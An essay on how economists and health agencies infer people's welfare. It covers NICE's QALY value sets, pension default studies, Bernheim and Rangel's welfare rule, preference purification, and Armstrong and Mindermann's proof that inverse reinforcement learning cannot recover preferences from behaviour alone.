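Asking patients to do a time trade-off would not satisfy him or Kahneman. Brazier and colleagues point out that a patient who values her own state this way has to imagine full health, which she may not have known for years, and then imagine dying sooner in exchange for it. Her answer is still a preference about a hypothetical future, so neither 0.56 nor 0.39 measures how dialysis feels.

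To measure experienced utility, Kahneman recommended contacting people at random moments of the day and asking how they feel. A less intrusive method is to ask them how they felt during each episode of the previous day. Researchers can then calculate the share of time in which a person's strongest negative feeling was stronger than the strongest positive one. Someone who feels that way for 4 of her 16 waking hours scores 25%. Economists object that people sacrifice nothing when they report a feeling, so it is unclear what a rating means or whether one person's 6 out of 10 is the same as another's. Robbins would have shared the doubt about comparing people, but it also applies to the time trade-off, because NICE assumes that a year of full health is worth the same to each patient when it adds their QALYs together.

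Measuring experience is also difficult in practice, because the people whose experience matters most are often too ill to take part. In a Swedish survey in which 46,169 people described and valued their own health, only 0.1%, or about 46 people, were at the worst level for mobility.

### Why England asks the public

NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), published by the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. Like the old set, the new one records the public's preferences. NICE's manuals require a representative sample of the population and a choice-based method. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency instead prefers appraisals by people who are in the health state being valued, according to *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020).

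In the foreword to a report of its Citizens Council, NICE explains why it turns to the public. It says that its advisers are qualified to make scientific judgements but have "no special legitimacy" to impose their own social values on the health service, and that the values guiding the service should broadly reflect those of the population, who use it as patients and pay for it as taxpayers.

This openly states a respectable normative theory about who has the right to decide, but the time trade-off is meant to measure how bad a health state is. Taxpayers may well be entitled to decide how much to spend on kidney disease and whether the sickest patients should come first, but that doesn't mean they know how bad dialysis is.

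The argument is stronger if we think of the public as future patients. A healthy person of 30 doesn't know which illnesses she will get, so by valuing all of them she is in effect choosing insurance for herself. Her own judgement then has the kind of authority Harsanyi gave it. But someone choosing insurance wants to know what the illnesses are like, and she can't learn much about that from a line on a form such as "severe problems walking about".

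In its case for the new value set, NICE argues that the old answers, from the early 1990s, are unlikely to reflect what people now care about. It also argues that measuring society's preferences more accurately will let it account more accurately for the health benefits of treatments. The interviews support the first claim, which is about the public. But the second is about patients, and it follows only if the public's preferences are the right measure of how much patients benefit.

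The change has large effects even though no patient's condition has changed. In a sample of 39 past decisions, the new values lowered the cost per QALY of cancer drugs by a median of 12%. For drugs that improve quality of life without prolonging it in other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, the cost per QALY rose by a median of 59%. Patients in all the appraisals now had more QALYs in total, with or without the new treatment. Part of the explanation is therefore probably the same as in the dialysis table, where counting years in poor health for more raises the value of prolonging life and lowers the value of relieving symptoms. NICE warns that the 59% is based on 11 estimates, and expects little effect on patients' access because small price cuts could offset it. The industry association, which has an interest in higher prices, thinks patients could lose some medicines.

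NICE also gives extra weight to treatments for severe illnesses, multiplying the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients are expected to lose enough of their future QALYs to the illness. The value set helps determine how many QALYs patients lose, and therefore which treatments qualify, but NICE expects the new value set to leave most of these weightings unchanged. Because anyone can read the multipliers, they are much easier to dispute than an assumption implicit in the word "benefit".

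### When people get used to being ill

Part of the gap between patients and the public arises because they describe the same state differently. Brazier and colleagues quote a man with a spinal cord injury who, answering a question about walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling". A healthy respondent reading the same words would have been valuing something different. More of the gap comes from adaptation. Sighted people asked about blindness tend to imagine going blind, whereas someone who has been blind for ten years is describing their ordinary life.

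Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 articles on whether patients' or the public's values for health states are more accurate, and found that both sides cite adaptation. Some writers prefer patients' values because the public forgets that people adapt, while others prefer the public's because patients who have adapted no longer notice what they have lost. The two sides could agree on how patients' ratings change over time and still disagree about whose values to prefer.

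People who discuss adaptation may mean different things by it. Some patients become more skilled at using the abilities they still have. Some change their activities, like a cyclist who loses the use of his legs and takes up wheelchair sport. Others change their goals or their idea of what health is. Some become more stoical, so that their happiness depends only on what they think they can still achieve.

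Two women who can no longer walk might each rate their lives at 0.8. The first has a job, a racing wheelchair and more friends than before. The second lives on the third floor of a building without a lift and has stopped wanting to go out. If we take both ratings at face value, the second woman's landlord can say that a lift would do her almost no good. Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction for this reason, since people in hopeless poverty may learn to be content with very little.

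The problem affects experienced utility as much as preferences. If the second woman really is cheerful most of the day, calling her at random moments will confirm it, and Kahneman's position implies that she is doing well. One can accept that and still want to install the lift because she would be happier with it. But if she would soon be exactly as cheerful as before, someone who counts only feelings has to call the lift a waste of money.

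Asking both women for their reasons would distinguish "I've learned to get about" from "there's no point in wanting things", so a value-as-reasons account does better here than either kind of number. But somebody still has to judge which answers describe a gain. A man of 80 who no longer minds that he can't run has also lowered his standard, and most people would call that good sense. And to divide a budget between dialysis and migraine, NICE would have to turn the reasons back into weights.

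Using the public's lower values ignores adaptation. It rates dialysis patients' lives as worse than the patients say they are, and makes keeping them alive look like poor value. Using the patients' higher values makes curing them look less worthwhile. A health service could use both, applying the patients' 0.56 when a treatment prolongs life and the public's 0.39 when it offers a cure. Both treatments in the table would then qualify. But the same year on dialysis would have two different values, so the QALY would no longer be a single scale. The service would have to defend the arrangement on moral grounds, perhaps by arguing that no patient should lose out for having coped well.

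### Feeling and what else people care about

Kahneman's critics can accept that people forecast their feelings badly but deny that feelings are all that matters. A dying woman turns down a stronger dose of morphine because she wants a clear head when her sons visit. If researchers called her at random moments, she would report more pain than the patient in the next bed, and a nurse who cared only about experienced utility would think she had chosen badly. But she knows what the pain is like and what the drug would do, and she has a reason for her choice. The students in the cold water had no comparable reason, so it is much easier to call their choice a mistake.

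On this view we should follow informed choices, whatever they aim at. We can then use some of Kahneman's evidence for a different purpose, to see where people need better information. *Are preferences over health states informed?* points out that satisfying uninformed preferences may not improve anyone's welfare, but adds that it isn't clear what respondents should know or how to test whether they know it. If they were told that dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, most would probably move their own ratings towards that figure without knowing how much of it came from skill and how much from resignation. An interviewer who explained the difference would have to describe resignation, and calling it "acceptance" rather than "giving up" could easily change the answers.

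More data would settle some of the disagreement. Researchers can test whether people underestimate how well they will adapt, whether more detailed descriptions close the gap, and whether a patient's rating predicts her mood three months later. If informed members of the public gave the same values as patients, and both matched what people felt from hour to hour, NICE would not need to choose between them. The case of the woman who refuses morphine suggests that they won't always match, however good the information is.

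We could also ask people which measure they want. *Sick but satisfied* examines how similar information, about satisfaction with life and with health, affects people's choices between health scenarios. If a large survey went further and asked directly, and 70% of respondents wanted the health service to go by what people choose rather than by how patients feel, NICE would have a good democratic reason to do so. But the survey would not show that choices are the better measure of how well patients' lives are going, since treating it as proof would assume that preferences settle such questions, which is the point in dispute. Although 69% of Kahneman's participants chose to repeat the long trial, he did not conclude that it hurt less.

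## Pension defaults: deciding which choices express a person's preferences

Kahneman's students made their choices when an experimenter asked them directly. Outside the laboratory, whoever designs a form also sets the default, which is what happens to people who never return it. In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance company changed the default for its pension plan, and far more of its new staff ended up saving for retirement.

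In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied the company's records. The plan was a 401(k), an account into which American employees pay part of their wages. Staff could contribute up to 15% of their pay, and after a year's service the company added 50 cents for each dollar they contributed, up to 6% of pay. Originally, anyone who wanted to join had to apply by form or telephone and choose a contribution rate and investments. From 1 April 1998, the company enrolled every recruit at 3% of pay, invested in a money market fund, unless the recruit declined. Recruits could still leave the plan or change their rate at any time.

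Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had worked at the company for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group 37% were in the plan, compared with 86% in the later group. Each person faced only one of the defaults, but the two groups were broadly alike.

The company had also stopped making recruits wait a year before they could join. To check whether this explained the rise, Madrian and Shea compared staff who had waited the full year with staff who became eligible sooner. Both groups had to sign up for themselves. After 15 to 27 months of service, 48.7% of the first group and 49.4% of the second had joined, so the waiting period made little difference. These figures also show that the 37% was low partly because the earlier group had been eligible for only three months when its participation was measured. But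 even a year later, its participation was far below 86%.

The default also influenced how much people saved. Of the participants hired under the new rule, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with about 10% of other participants. Including those who didn't join, 65% of new recruits contributed 3%. Madrian and Shea calculate that people who would otherwise have saved nothing account for only 53 of those 65 percentage points. The other 12% of recruits would probably have joined anyway at a different rate, usually a higher one. Among participants, the average contribution fell from 7.4% to 4.4% of pay. If we count non-participants as contributing zero, the average rose from about 2.7% to 3.8%. So the new rule got more people to save, but it also led some people to save less than they otherwise would have.

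Suppose the two groups would have behaved identically under the same rule, and that nobody joins only when the default is to stay out. Then 37% of recruits join under either rule, 14% stay out under either rule, and the remaining 49% follow the default. Using the participation rate from a year later reduces this last group to a little over a third of recruits. An economist who infers preferences from behaviour would conclude that these people's preference between cash and a pension reverses when the default changes. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern to inertia and to employees taking the default as the company's advice. Neither explanation establishes what the employees wanted. Someone who ignores the form may want a pension but keep putting off joining, want the cash but keep putting off opting out, or never have formed a view.

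### A ranking built from conflicting choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to rank options when choices conflict like this. They describe each decision by a set of options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses, but that a planner acting for her treats as irrelevant to how good the result is. Examples are the order of the options, the time of the choice, and what happens if she does nothing. C(X, d) is the set of options in X that she is willing to choose under d.

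Under their rule, x ranks above y if she never chooses y when x is also available. In symbols, x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any decision (X, d) that counts and offers both x and y.

Suppose a recruit called Ruth receives forms, each with two boxes, one already ticked, and can move the tick. She responds as follows.

| Boxes on the form | Ruth's choice if the first box is ticked | Ruth's choice if the second box is ticked |
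|---|---|---|
| Stay out / save 3% | Stay out | Save 3% |
| Stay out / save 15% | Stay out | Stay out |
| Save 3% / save 15% | Save 3% | Save 3% |

Ruth never chooses to save 15%, even when its box is already ticked, and we assume she wouldn't choose it on a form with all three boxes either. Staying out and saving 3% therefore both rank above saving 15%. But she sometimes stays out when she could save 3%, and sometimes saves 3% when she could stay out, so neither ranks above the other. The ranking is incomplete, and the company can't use it to decide which of the two should be her default.

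The planner can complete the ranking by discarding some of Ruth's choices. If he ignores every form on which "stay out" was ticked, her only remaining choice in the first row is "save 3%", and her ranking becomes 3%, then staying out, then 15%. If he instead ignores every form on which "save 3%" was ticked, it becomes staying out, then 3%, then 15%. Both rankings are complete, but they differ on whether Ruth prefers saving 3% to staying out, which is what the company wanted to know.

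Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a cycle like the stamp collector's. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice that counts. But because their rule never overrules such a choice, anything Ruth picks under any condition that counts is acceptable. If all her choices count, she has no complaint about either default.

### Which features and which choices to ignore

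The planner has to decide which features of a decision are ancillary before he can use the rule. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that he could instead treat every feature as part of the options, so that "saving 3% after signing up" and "saving 3% after being enrolled" are different options. But each option would then appear in only one decision, so he would get no guidance from Ruth's choices. Broome raised the same difficulty about Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

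Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for you, so its colour belongs to the option. But it would no longer be true that you chose it yourself on a Tuesday, so that fact is a condition of the choice. The test works well for pre-ticked boxes but less well for someone who would be proud of having decided to save, because her pride depends on having made the decision herself, which is irrelevant under the test. They allow other analysts to draw the line elsewhere and say that their tools will work wherever it is drawn, so the planner must decide for himself which differences matter.

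He must also decide which choices to discard. Bernheim and Rangel's main ground for discarding one is that the person misperceived her options. They imagine a man who chooses x when someone describes the alternatives aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we should go by his choice of x. Their real example is American visitors to Britain who look only left and step in front of a car. The visitors know which side the British drive on, but they aren't attending to it at the kerb. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation like these and the person's choices in other situations contradict it. They would identify suspect situations using evidence ranging from simple tests of knowledge to brain scans.

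This ground for discarding choices fits their reason for respecting choices, which is that choices can guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". A diner who misreads a French menu and receives tripe has not chosen tripe in the sense that matters, so a friend who orders for her next time shows no disrespect by avoiding it. This is a good justification, but it is a normative one, and it doesn't help much with pensions. The planner could discard the choices of any employees who wrongly thought the company had worked out that 3% was right for them. But an employee who leaves the form in a drawer for a year, knowing what it is, has not misperceived anything.

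Choices that change over time raise the same problem. Suppose a woman chooses a month before payday to save, then chooses to spend when payday comes. One planner may trust the earlier choice because temptation did not affect it. Another may trust the later one because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel say that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". They also explain why asking her which choice should count doesn't help. She would have to answer before payday, so her answer would be another choice made from a distance. And if her answer had special authority, one could ask for a further choice about that answer, and so on without end.

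In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) uses "the good and the bad" for what economists try to infer from choices and "the ugly" for the inconsistency of those choices. In his later defence of the approach, he excludes only choices in which people misunderstand how their options lead to outcomes. A planner must still defer to people about what they want for its own sake, but need not defer to their beliefs about how to get it.

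For example, £1,000 left for 30 years at 5% interest grows to about £4,300. Someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect £2,500. If she refuses to invest when told the interest rate but agrees when told the final sum, the planner can discard the refusal. He can check which choice rests on a misunderstanding, because someone told only the rate might pay to learn the final sum, but someone who knows the final sum has no reason to pay to learn the rate.

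On this view, weakness of will does not count as a misunderstanding. A woman who spends her wages on payday still wants what she buys, and a planner who calls her weak is disagreeing with her about what to pursue. The form in the drawer therefore stays in the data, and its owner's options stay unranked. This approach is the easiest way of repairing preferences to defend, because the planner corrects people only about facts. It still depends on the normative theory that people have authority over their ends but not over their beliefs about means. The boundary between the two is also hard to draw. A man of 25 may know to the penny what his pension will be worth but have no idea what it is like to be poor at 80. It isn't obvious whether he misunderstands the option or just doesn't care about it.

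### Wanting with all the facts

According to full-information theories, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, including how each possible life would feel. The young man's case would therefore depend on what he would want if he knew what poverty at 80 is like. Harsanyi's "true" preferences are one version of this idea. In Peter Railton's refinement, the informed self acts as an adviser and says what she would want her actual, uninformed self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew, he would want himself to want clear fluids. The refinement matters because an informed self doesn't need some of the things that uninformed people need, such as a guidebook.

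In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected that no such adviser may be available for choices between whole lives, as opposed to drinks. Sobel argued that to compare life in an enclosed convent with life as a touring musician, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But a nun who remembers twenty years of touring doesn't know what the convent is like for a woman who entered at 18 and never wondered about anything else. Sobel doubted that an adviser who lived one life, forgot it, lived the other and then recovered both sets of memories would have a single point of view that we had reason to trust.

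Rosati questions the authority of a fully informed adviser. A squeamish or easily discouraged person couldn't take in every fact about her possible lives without losing those traits. The adviser she became might care about different things, and it is unclear why the original person should be bound by that adviser's advice. A supporter of the theory can require the adviser to keep the traits that make someone who she is, but the facts don't determine which traits those are, so somebody has to decide.

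Full-information theorists openly offer a normative account of a person's good, but "full information" gives a planner too little guidance. He could show the young man a film about a pensioner who can't afford heating, and another about the holidays with his children he would miss if he saved. Both films are accurate and relevant, and the one the young man watches last may decide what he wants.

### The reasoner in the cafeteria

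Bernheim expects some inconsistency to remain after people's errors have been corrected. Other economists assume that correcting the errors would reveal consistent preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. "Preference purification" means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that economists who do this imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and never explain how this agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

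Their main target is the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who recommend designing choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". In Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing them. Sunstein and Thaler want her to be guided by what the customers would choose if they had complete information, full attention, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control.

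Infante and colleagues imagine such a customer, SuperReasoner, who has all those powers but otherwise shares the tastes and feelings of Joe, an ordinary man who takes cream cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. If SuperReasoner concludes that fruit is better, he has the self-control to take it. But he may weigh the pleasure of the cake against the benefits of the fruit and reach no conclusion. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning if he takes it. So the director could remove all of Joe's errors and still not discover which food he prefers.

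Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, sets out an argument by the economist Michael Mandler that bears on whether a rational person must rank every pair of options, a requirement called completeness. The usual argument for completeness, that anyone can be made to choose between two options by a threat of something much worse, treats a preference as a choice. The usual argument for transitivity, that a dealer could exploit someone with cyclic preferences, treats a preference as a judgement about what makes one better off. Threatening SuperReasoner would make him pick a dessert, but it wouldn't give him a judgement he lacked. Infante and colleagues add that if he invented a ranking to satisfy the demand for completeness, we would learn nothing about Joe.

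They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Price ranks those options regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The coffee mugs in an experiment they describe have no such ranking. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. It is hard to argue that this difference in wording justifies doubling the price, but that doesn't show which price is wrong.

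Bernheim and Rangel's rule can be applied to the mugs without choosing between the two valuations. If one person had both, she would take $8 over the mug and the mug over $3 under either wording, so the rule ranks those options. Her choice between the mug and $5 would depend on the wording, so the rule leaves them unranked. Infante and colleagues call the rule "rather unhelpful" as a guide for a planner, and treat discarding suspect choices as a form of purification. But Bernheim and Rangel explicitly avoid assuming hidden objectives, so the objection about an inner agent hardly applies to their basic rule, though it does apply to a planner who keeps discarding choices until the ranking is complete.

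The charge fits other proposals better. Infante and colleagues describe one for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The patient's answers conflict with expected utility theory. The economists who made the proposal would estimate how far he misjudged probabilities and how much extra weight he gave to losses, remove both distortions, and let the doctor follow the corrected preferences. They explicitly state that expected utility is the right normative model for such decisions. But if the patient resembles Allais's prudent chooser, who cares about certainty for its own sake, the correction removes something he cares about because the model doesn't allow for it.

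Someone who favours purification can answer the complaint about psychology by dropping the inner agent and saying that the purified ranking is just the one that makes a person's attitudes coherent. But a valuation of $3.12 under both wordings would be as coherent as one of $7.12, so the planner can't choose between them on coherence alone. Programmers face a similar problem when they try to separate errors from goals in the behaviour a machine observes.

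### Learning not to want a pension

Consistent choices can also be a poor guide. A cleaner who has never known anyone with a private pension may come to think that retirement is for other people. If she understands the figures and opts out whichever box is ticked by default, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks staying out above saving 3% in her case. An employer who gave pensions only to managers could then cite her choices as evidence that cleaners lose nothing.

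Philosophers call the cleaner's preference adaptive if she has it because better options were closed to her. Patients' adaptation to illness raised a related worry, but here other people could have kept the options open. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox may be wrong about the grapes, but the cleaner need not be wrong about anything, and she may even be right to opt out if she needs the 3% for her rent.

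Elster looked at how the preference came about. In his account, an adaptive preference forms without the person noticing, to relieve the frustration of wanting what she can't have. But harmless preferences can arise in the same way. A pianist who fails to win a place in an orchestra may slowly come to love teaching, and few people would think her love of teaching should be disregarded.

Martha Nussbaum instead compares what the person has come to accept with a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be. Such a list can distinguish the pianist, who has a good life, from someone who has grown used to hunger. But it is a substantive theory of a decent life, and it goes far beyond correcting errors. If officials discount preferences formed under deprivation, poor people will also have less say than rich people over what is done for them. An employer can reduce this risk by using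 the list only to decide which options to make available. He could offer the cleaner a pension that doesn't reduce her take-home pay, and then accept her answer.

Her reasons would help him design the offer. If she says "I need the money for rent," the contribution is the obstacle, while "people like me don't retire" suggests she has never taken the offer seriously. If he knew only that she consistently refused, he would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

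### How much the repairs bring in from outside

Edelman and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that every such repair relies on normative ideas that can't be derived from preferences. They describe welfare economists as excluding choices made under ancillary conditions such as addiction. Bernheim and Rangel use the term somewhat differently, since a choice made under an ancillary condition can still count. They exclude situations in which someone processes information badly. In the case of addiction, they argue that cues associated with a drug can disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards, so choices made around those cues rest on faulty forecasts.

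The charge still holds after this correction, because the planner still needs a view about which features are irrelevant and which errors disqualify a choice. But Edelman and colleagues go too far in saying that the repairs rely on judgements about human flourishing and authenticity. We can discount a tourist's step into the traffic by assuming only that people should get what they meant to choose. Nussbaum's list does require an account of flourishing. The adviser with all the facts and the doctor's commitment to expected utility fall between these two in how much they assume. We can therefore accept the dependence claim for all of them and still prefer the repair that assumes least.

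Not all defenders of preferences hide their assumptions. In a footnote about economists who claim to improve on people's choices, Bernheim and Rangel write that "we would prefer to see those judgments stated explicitly". They made this disclosure claim seventeen years before *Full-Stack Alignment*.

Edelman and colleagues also object that repairs work only by exclusion, and the pension case supports them. After the planner discards every choice based on a misunderstanding, he may still have no ranking for a large share of the staff. Asking for reasons would help with some of them. "I'm paying off a loan at 20%" is a reason to stay out, while "I never got round to it" isn't. But an employee who never got round to it may have no settled reasons for joining either, and may invent some if pressed. The company could abolish the default and require each recruit to tick a box. Everyone would then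 give an answer, but some would tick the first box just to finish the paperwork.

### Valuing the opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, proposes in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, instead of ranking outcomes for them. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the project as an attempt to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the normative basis of economics. A contractarian asks what each person could agree to from their own point of view, rather than what a planner would choose for everyone. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that this approach puts opportunity before welfare and before particular parts of well-being, such as health.

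In its simplest form, the idea is that having more options is good for a person, whatever she chooses and even if she would choose differently tomorrow. In markets, this means people should be free to make any exchange that everyone involved is willing to make. This doesn't require anyone's preferences to be consistent. The owner of the mug can sell it for $5 or keep it, and no economist has to work out whether it is really worth $3.12 or $7.12 to her.

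Sugden avoids the problem of recovering preferences by adopting a different normative theory, which he states and defends but which people can reject. A gambler who asks a casino to turn him away wants fewer options, and if more opportunity is always better for him, the casino does him no good by agreeing. The theory gives a more attractive answer about the cleaner. If only managers can join the pension plan, she lacks an opportunity that they have, and the fact that she doesn't want to join doesn't justify excluding her. But a right to save 3% of a wage that barely covers the rent is not much of an opportunity, and deciding what would make it a real one requires a view about which sacrifices a person can reasonably be expected to make.

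The theory also seems unable to help the American company choose its default. Under either rule, recruits could contribute anything from nothing to 15% of their pay and could change their minds later, so they had the same opportunities apart from the trouble of filling in a form. By Sugden's standard, making everyone save 3% would have been worse than either rule, because it would have removed an option. But the company still had to decide what to do about people who never replied, and the default determined whether those people saved at all.

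## Inferring goals from behaviour: a proof that extra assumptions are needed

The usual technique for programming a computer to learn what people want by watching them is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns rewards and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. But nobody has told the program which of the people's actions are attempts to get something and which are slips or habits.

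Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate the technique to revealed preference and distinguish two uses for it. One is to imitate behaviour, as when a program copies a skilled driver. The program can work with rewards the driver never cared about, as long as they produce good driving. The other is to find out what somebody wants, which requires the inferred rewards to match what that person values.

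Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to correctly infer a person's preferences when the person may be irrational. They published the result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). An earlier draft, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), sets out the argument at length.

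### Three explanations of a slice of cake

The argument uses three terms. A policy, π, lists what a person would do in every situation she might face. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all her skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias.

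Suppose that Nora always takes cake when she could have fruit. At least four combinations of planner and reward function predict this.

| Explanation | R(cake) | R(fruit) | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and likes cake | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward |
| She is perverse and likes fruit | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| She acts from habit and likes fruit | −1 | 1 | Picks cake, whatever the rewards |
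| She acts from habit and likes neither | 0 | 0 | Picks cake, whatever the rewards |

A friend who orders for Nora should choose cake if the first explanation is right and fruit if the second or third is. Watching her choose more desserts won't help, because all four explanations predict that she will choose cake every time. Asking her won't help either if her answer is just more behaviour to explain. If she says she loves cake, the perverse Nora may have wanted to say she loves fruit and failed to do what she wanted, as she does when she chooses dessert.

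The theorem generalises the table. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Since such a planner exists for any R, a complete record of what someone would do in all circumstances rules out no reward function.

Nora's behaviour does rule out some combinations of planner and rewards. If she picks the option with the highest reward, for example, she can't prefer fruit. So an observer who already knows either the planner or the rewards can learn something about the other.

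Armstrong and Mindermann then ask how badly a helper could go wrong. They measure this by regret, in a technical sense: the gap between the reward a plan earns and the most that any plan could have earned. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that plan π can expect under R, and V*(R) for the highest total available. The regret is V*(R) − V(π, R) if R is correct. If the opposite reward function, −R, is correct, it is V*(−R) + V(π, R). Adding the two gives

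V*(R) + V*(−R),

which doesn't depend on the plan. Whatever the helper does, the regret must therefore be at least half this sum under one of the two reward functions. In Nora's case the sum is 2. Serving cake risks a regret of 2 if she likes fruit, serving fruit risks the same if she likes cake, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 either way. Since her behaviour is compatible with both reward functions, a friend who has watched her for years can guarantee no better result than a stranger with a coin.

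This is a statement about the worst case, and it allows for the perverse Nora, a possibility nobody would take seriously in everyday life.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Perhaps we can reject the perverse and habitual versions of Nora as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result, the more surprising of the two, addresses this reply.

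Complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose Nora's policy is more realistic, so that she usually takes cake, has fruit after a heavy lunch, and grabs whatever is nearest when she is late. H is the shortest program that reproduces this policy. Any combination of planner and reward function that predicts her behaviour also contains enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than H. But three absurd combinations come very close to this minimum.

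1. The planner runs H and ignores the reward function, which is zero everywhere. Nora wants nothing.
2. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function runs H and gives 1 to whatever action comes out and 0 to the rest. Nora wants to do exactly what she does.
3. The planner picks the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever H produces and 0 to the rest. Nora wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always fails.

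Each takes H and a few extra lines. An assistant that adopted the second would never correct Nora, because on that view she makes no mistakes.

The sensible explanation, in which she likes some foods more than others and is careless when she is late, seems to need a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this by looking at how far each of her actions falls short of the best available one. The shortfall is the same in every situation under the absurd combinations, but under the sensible one it varies, from nothing on a quiet Sunday to a lot when she has a train to catch. A program for the sensible combination must contain her mistakes as well as her policy, which makes it longer unless the mistakes are easy to calculate from the policy. They don't prove that no easy calculation exists, and they acknowledge that finding one would undermine this part of the argument.

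A critic could object that Nora's brain presumably produces her behaviour by applying her real habits of thought to something like her real goals. In that case H, the shortest program for her behaviour, might do the same, and it would already contain the sensible combination. The absurd combinations would then be slightly longer, since each has to include H and add something. Nobody knows whether the shortest description of a human being has this form. It might have a dozen interacting parts, none of them clearly a goal or an error.

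Even if the critic is right about H, the sensible Nora has an exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and replace "pick the highest" with "pick the lowest", the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long as before. So by preferring short programs, we can't reliably distinguish a woman who wants cake and pursues it from one who hates cake and fails every time she tries to avoid it. This argument doesn't depend on any guess about brains, and I think it is the strongest part of the second result.

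The result assumes a reasonable programming language, in which a minus sign or an instruction to pick the largest number takes little space. Somebody could design a language that expressed the sensible explanation of Nora's behaviour in a single symbol, but they would have to know the explanation beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains if the measure of simplicity includes a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd combinations, but not a mixture that used the first on some occasions and the second on the rest.

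In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong accepts that physics has the same problem, since anyone can write down a silly theory that makes all the same predictions as general relativity, and explains why this doesn't matter to physicists. An engineer can use either of two theories that will always make the same predictions, but two accounts of Nora that predict the same behaviour can still imply that her friend should order different desserts.

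### Normative assumptions, and which of them are normative

To choose between the accounts, an observer has to add an assumption that favours one combination of planner and reward function over another that produces the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Formally, it changes the probability the observer gives each combination before seeing any data.

In one example, a contestant at a spelling bee is asked to spell "normative". He says "N... O... A...", swears, calls himself an idiot, turns red and looks at his feet. Anyone in the audience would conclude that he wanted to get it right. Under the theorem, he could also have wanted to get it wrong, or wanted an excuse to swear in public. An observer can exclude these possibilities by assuming that shame and regret are evidence about what a person wants. But the assumption needs limits, because a program that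 simply tried to minimise embarrassment would keep him away from spelling bees.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give a more varied list of assumptions. One is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. A third is that an idealised version of a person's preferences should leave out their unconscious prejudices and fears.

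The word "normative" is too broad here. The dependence claim requires a view about what matters or whose judgement counts, but the assumption that shouting people are usually angry is ordinary psychology, which a researcher could check against heart rates, hormones and what the person does next. A useful test is whether two people who agreed about everything that goes on in somebody's mind could still disagree about the assumption. They could still disagree about morals and tastes, but hardly about whether shouting people are usually angry.

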